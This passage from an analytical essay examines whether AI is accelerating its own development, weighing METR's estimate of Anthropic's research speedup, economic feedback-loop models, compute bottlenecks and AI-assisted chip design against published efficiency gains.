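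The most striking labour figure covers AI development in general, not only the compute stack. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

#### From lines of code to research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times as much code means for a researcher's total output. The simplest version assumes that a researcher spent half the working day on code before AI, and that AI doesn't help with anything else. In a standard economic model, output is then

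output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

This model assumes that code can partly replace other work. The true degree is unknown, but it makes little difference to total output. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would move their time to other tasks and spend only 17% of it on code. Producing eight times the code would then require AI to make coding about 23 times faster, and total output would be 2.75 times as high. If code is a good substitute, researchers would spend 83% of their time on it. AI would then need to make coding only about five times faster to produce the same amount of code, and total output would be 2.9 times as high.

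The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code uses 1.83 times as many lines as the old code for the same work, and AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Some of the new code may also be of little use, such as a display of a project's tasks that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times and notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

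Researchers also need computers for their experiments, so an AI company's progress rises by less than its researchers' output. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With this formula, 2.5 times the labour makes research about 66% faster. The two Google gains make it 0.8% faster, and the generous case makes it 23% faster. The exponents are uncertain, and the formula leaves out the benefit of using extra computation in the final training run. But even if the labour exponent were half as large, the extra labour would still speed up research much more than the published efficiency gains.

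#### Why time savings are hard to measure

The labour estimates are much less reliable than kernel timings. In METR's early-2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the result is a good reason to distrust self-reports, including Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its own staff, in which the median answer was a fourfold gain in output.

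Better tools have also made the experiment harder to run. METR (2026) pays developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks with AI and others without it. A growing share don't want to take part if they have to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them unaided. The study therefore tends to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

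Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. In July 2026, Jaeho Lee and Kwa published an analysis for Epoch AI that used language models to make this estimate, assuming an experienced engineer, for each contribution by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code. On 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, the estimated total for the day exceeded 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do that much unaided work in a day, so AI must be helping if the estimates are roughly right. But the estimates give only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less.

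### Catalogues and proposed metrics

People were collecting examples of AI improving AI well before language models designed circuits. *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a list from 2022, included DeepMind's datacenter cooling, GitHub's Copilot programming assistant, and the use of one neural network to design another. A follow-up at the end of that year, *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, added examples from readers, such as Google research on designing accelerators with machine learning.

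The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, later published a larger catalogue, Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI*. It was last updated in October 2023, before AlphaEvolve and Jalapeño. These lists show that AI was already contributing at many points, but not how much it contributed, since a cooling system and a programming assistant each count as one entry.

Newer proposals try to measure how much AI contributes. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that forecasters who want to know how close AI is to doing AI research itself rely too heavily on trends that are easy to measure. O\*NET is a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also sets out indicators to watch.

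*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of a lab's research budget goes on capital, such as computers, instead of salaries. Time records would especially help with estimates like Kwa's by showing whether researchers had moved towards coding or away from it. For the compute stack, the most useful addition would be a simpler test in which a company runs the same training job with and without its AI-written improvements and publishes both times.

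## What the record implies for feedback-loop models of AI progress

A feedback loop can exist without making AI progress accelerate. Faster kernels and better chips give AI companies more computation for research, which leads to better AI, but new improvements also get harder to find. Economists' models weigh these two effects against each other. Published gains in the compute stack help estimate one part of the first effect, and that part looks small.

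### When a loop accelerates progress

Many of these models build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Its main equation can take this form:

growth rate of *E* = *k* × *R*^λ × *E*^(−β)

- *E* is efficiency. If new methods halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, *E* doubles.
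- *R* is research input, which combines the work of human and AI researchers with the computing power for their experiments.
- λ measures how much extra input helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling *R* makes progress about 52% faster. It doesn't double the pace, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4 and *R* stays the same, each doubling of *E* lowers the growth rate by 24%.
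- *k* is a constant that sets the units.

The feedback comes from *R*. Suppose that *R* rises by *s*% whenever *E* rises by 1%, so that *R* is proportional to *E*^*s*. (This *s* is unrelated to the speedup in Amdahl's law.) The growth rate is then proportional to *E*^(λ*s* − β), and it increases as *E* rises only if λ*s* is greater than β. Writing *r* for λ/β, the condition is

*s* × *r* > 1

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, *r* is 1.5, so *s* must exceed 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The table shows how the growth rate changes when *E* doubles.

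| *s* | *s* × *r* | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24% lower |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 21% lower |
| 0.67 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 1.5 | 15% higher |

An *s* of 0.1 is far below the threshold, but it still speeds up progress. Companies keep hiring people and buying chips, so *R* would grow even without help from AI. If that outside growth is steady, progress settles at 1/(1 − *s* × *r*) times the rate it would have had without feedback. With an *s* of 0.1, AI progress is 18% faster for as long as the outside growth continues. If *s* × *r* were 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast, even though the feedback would still be below the threshold.

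The best estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives their central values as 1.2 to 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. If these estimates are right, *s* has to exceed a threshold between 0.53 and 0.83.

Forecasters often ask only whether *r* is above 1 because they are thinking of a company that has fully automated its research. When *E* doubles, that company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *s* is about 1 if nothing else limits research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

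### What the cases say about *s*

AI research is only partly automated in 2026, so *s* has to come from measurements. The compute stack affects it by supplying more computation for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula for research speed, the 1.7% extra computation from Google's scheduling rule and Gemini kernel raises *R* by about 0.8%.

If *E* tripled over the same year, its logarithm rose by 1.10. Dividing 0.008 by 1.10 gives an *s* of about 0.007, roughly a hundredth of the 0.67 in the example. The generous case, with 59% more computation, gives an *s* of 0.19 if the whole increase came in one year and 0.04 if it was spread over five.

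Saved labour contributes more. Kwa's estimate that Anthropic's researchers get 2.5 times as much done implies an *s* of about 0.3, assuming the gain took 18 months to appear. All of these values are probably too high, because the AI systems behind the gains also improved through larger training runs, but the calculation attributes the whole improvement to *E*.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. In their model, AI progress accelerates by itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% since the launch of coding agents.

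That is three fifths of the threshold. If the ratio carries over to the simpler model, *s* × *r* is about 0.6, and AI would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The 9% is based on AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, and such reports have been badly wrong before. Cunningham and colleagues also think the return has recently been rising, so they don't rule out passing the threshold soon.

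The compute-stack cases provide much less evidence about *r*. They do show ideas getting harder to find within one program. For example, Google's engineers kept removing inefficiencies from XLA, which left less for the next tuner to improve. But a kernel can't run faster than its hardware allows, and nobody knows whether training methods are near a similar limit.

The cases also give little evidence about which research tasks AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: AI does more research per unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. A faster kernel directly has only the first effect. It lets a company run more copies of the same model, but those copies can't do any new tasks.

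Nearly all the successful cases had a quick automatic score, but much of AI research has no such score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The researchers found none of them useful. A lab whose AI writes excellent kernels could therefore still depend on people to decide what to study, and if so, *s* would stop rising at some point.

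### The main forecasting models

#### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He bases this on effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. He estimates how much more of it full automation requires and how quickly it will grow. According to the Astral Codex Ten article *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, his answer is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

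The main assumption is that capabilities rise continuously with training compute and with work on algorithms. In this framework, every gain from the compute stack counts as a little more effective compute. At recent growth rates, though, a one-time gain of 1.7% brings each milestone forward by only a few days. Only a gain that grows with each generation of AI would noticeably change the three years.

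#### Forethought's three loops

*Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, divides the feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips, and in the chip production loop, it helps make more of them. Forethought expects companies to automate the software loop first and chip production last.

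AI-written kernels, compiler tuning and scheduling rules belong in the software loop, because they apply to chips a company already owns. The work on Jalapeño, AMD's processors and TPU layouts belongs in the chip technology loop. None of the cases concerns chip factories, so they provide no evidence about the third loop, chip production.

The division is useful because the loops can add to each other. Forethought argues that software and chip technology together might sustain an acceleration even if software alone can't. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both hardware and software research could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Weak evidence for one loop therefore doesn't rule out acceleration.

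#### GATE

*GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, models the whole economy. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of how AI automates work and how the economy grows. Investment depends on conditions in the simulated economy, and expanding quickly carries extra costs. This adds a financial feedback loop in which automation raises output and the extra output can pay for more computing.

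More efficient chips or kernels would make that computing cheaper. Training compute has grown mostly because companies spend more, so the money loop may matter more than any technical gain in the compute stack. Users can set GATE's parameters themselves, so it is better suited to comparing scenarios than to testing whether a loop is already strong.

#### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, models when AI will reach a series of milestones and how much each one will speed up research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, in large part because it assumes smaller speedups before full automation.

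The model originally relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers. For the second, they subtract one from the speedup, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and project it forward to the level they expect at full automation. Their forecasts hardly changed, but less than three months later they had to revise them drastically.

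### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The revision followed METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's staff reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that training compute had not grown fast enough to explain this, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

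In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under their earlier model, the probability of a speedup that large by November was below 4%, even with the settings of the author who expected the fastest progress. They now forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI.

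#### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Effective compute grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If it grows twice as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to make up the difference. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 10×, algorithmic progress would have to become about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

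Algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI speeds up only the labour, labour has to increase by the square of the required speedup, so a two- to threefold speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly ten. Kwa's figure of 2.5 is much lower, but it covers only help with coding in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

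The published efficiency gains account for little of either estimate. The two gains from Google would speed up research by less than 1%. Anthropic may have better kernels than anyone has reported, but most of a 1.7× speedup probably came from saved labour.

#### How far to trust the estimate

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Outsiders can examine the benchmark scores but not the main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where AI systems improve fastest.

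Lorica reports that the result also depends on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Even so, it comes from an outside team with access to unreleased results and is the most direct evidence so far about the strength of the whole loop.

Forecasters disagree about what the record implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. When Lifland and colleagues filtered their model to match the 1.7× speedup, its median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The forecasts are close together because they all start from the same recent trend, and they would all be wrong if that trend didn't last.

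A doubled pace is also not yet a self-sustaining acceleration because, as Cotra points out, ideas get harder to find while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace.

### How long each loop takes

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the full delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. This delay differs greatly between layers of the compute stack.

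| Loop | Example | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software, same AI model | New kernel or scheduling rule | Days of search, then checks |
| Software, new AI model | Training run | Three months or more |
| Chip technology | Jalapeño | Nine months from first RTL to tape-out, then about a year to deployment |
| Chip production | New factory | Years |

Suppose each trip round a loop makes research 10% more productive. The gains compound to 46% a year if a trip takes three months, but only about 5% if it takes two years. A chip improvement would have to be several times as large as a software improvement to speed up progress as much.

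A kernel search can finish in days, which makes it the fastest loop in the stack, but it doesn't dominate because it also has one of the lowest limits on total improvement. For a kernel that already runs at 80% of the hardware's maximum speed, two improvements of 10% use up most of what is left. That limit holds at least until a new chip or model gives the search something new to optimize.

A faster kernel also helps research in two ways. It immediately lets a company run more experiments and more copies of its research agents. The same gain can help produce a smarter model, but only after another training run, which Chan and colleagues say can last three months or more. Companies can shorten this wait by post-training an existing model further, but it is unclear how much improvement that can bring.

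The chip technology loop is slow enough that the AI used to help design a chip is out of date by the time the chip arrives. OpenAI used GPT-4o when it started designing Jalapeño, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra before the chip was due to enter service.

### Whether scarce compute limits the software loop

If AI supplies nearly unlimited research labour, the software loop may run short of computing power for testing ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, they are complements and the scarcer one holds back research.

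A standard formula shows how much is at stake. With labour *L* and compute *C* equally important at the start, research input is

*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes *R* = √(*L* × *C*). The table shows how much *R* grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |
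| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |

If σ is 0.5, a million AI researchers could at most double the research input, but if σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in labour would make it 30 times as large.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated that labour and compute are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that accounts for the growing size of leading AI models, since larger AI models may require larger experiments.

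The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. The transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale, so a small test would have greatly understated its value. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve those extrapolations.

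One analysis concludes that the available data rule out a software-driven explosion in AI progress if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether experiments do. With a fixed stock of chips, training runs would stop growing, so experiments would stop needing more compute. But the number of large experiments would not increase either, so compute could still limit progress. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents did much of the research.

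Greenblatt's formula, which has a σ of 1, takes a middle position, but even there the bottleneck could keep *s* × *r* below the threshold. If a company fully automated its research but had a fixed amount of compute, its AI labour would grow in proportion to *E*, but *R* would grow only as *E*^0.55. With *r* at 1.5, *s* × *r* would be 0.83, below the threshold, and with *r* at 1.9 it would be 1.05, just above it. This assumes that better AI only adds researchers. If it also makes them better at choosing experiments, *s* could be higher.

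METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence against a severe near-term shortage of experimental compute, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The disputed value of σ also determines how much the compute stack matters. If labour has grown a hundredfold, another 1% of compute raises research input by about 1% when σ is 0.5, but by only 0.09% when σ is 2. A low σ therefore makes efficient kernels, schedulers and chips more valuable, and it is also a reason to doubt a purely software-driven explosion.

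Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. A shortage would affect AI research less than most fields, because agents can test a change to a training program and learn from the result.

### "Gains are about 1%, so there is no loop"

This inference holds only if the 1% includes every important way in which AI speeds up AI research, but it leaves out labour, which probably contributes far more than faster kernels do. If METR's estimate is even roughly right, the conclusion is false for Anthropic.

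The strength of the loop also depends on how much better AI had to become to produce the 1%. In Greenblatt's formula, 1% more compute gives about 0.45% more research input. If a 2% rise in *E* were enough to produce that gain, *s* would be more than 0.2, and the loop through compute alone would be fairly strong. If it took a threefold rise, *s* would be about 0.004. The second case is much closer to what happened, since AlphaEvolve depended on years of progress in language models.

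The gains published so far from the compute stack are much too small to sustain an acceleration by themselves. This narrower version of the inference is well supported, and it would become stronger if new generations of AI kept producing whole-job gains of about 1% or less. The shrinking waste in XLA gives some support for this.

The system gain could instead grow with each generation. Results on single operations point that way, since newer models beat PyTorch on a much larger share of those in KernelBench than the first models did. But without newer figures from Google, it is unclear whether whole jobs show the same trend.

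### "AI designs its own chips, so the loop has begun"

Machine learning's contributions to its own compute stack form a feedback loop in a weak sense, but such loops aren't new. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for about 50 years, and Cunningham and colleagues note that AI has had feedback loops for a long time. The loop is interesting only if it can accelerate AI progress without further growth in people or spending.

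Before a feedback loop can form, AI has to contribute more than the engineers would have achieved anyway. Jalapeño's smaller arithmetic units probably meet this condition, but most of the chip's advantage over Nvidia's chips has other causes and doesn't count.

The extra computation then has to be used for AI research. Jalapeño only runs finished models, but OpenAI could use it to run research agents, and as agents do more of the work, inference becomes a larger part of research input. OpenAI would still need other companies' chips to train its next model.

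Finally, the loop has to be strong enough, and automation alone doesn't guarantee that. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find fast enough or some input runs short. Even an AI that designed an entire chip without help would not accelerate progress if each new chip improved the next AI only slightly.

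The inference would be stronger if OpenAI's second and third chips took less time than the first with the same number of engineers, or if AI saved a larger share of each new chip's area. So far, AMD's CPU blocks have improved less than Jalapeño's arithmetic units, which suggests that gains shrink when the starting design is better. If AI were speeding up chip design across the industry, chip performance per dollar should eventually grow faster than the recent 1.49× a year.
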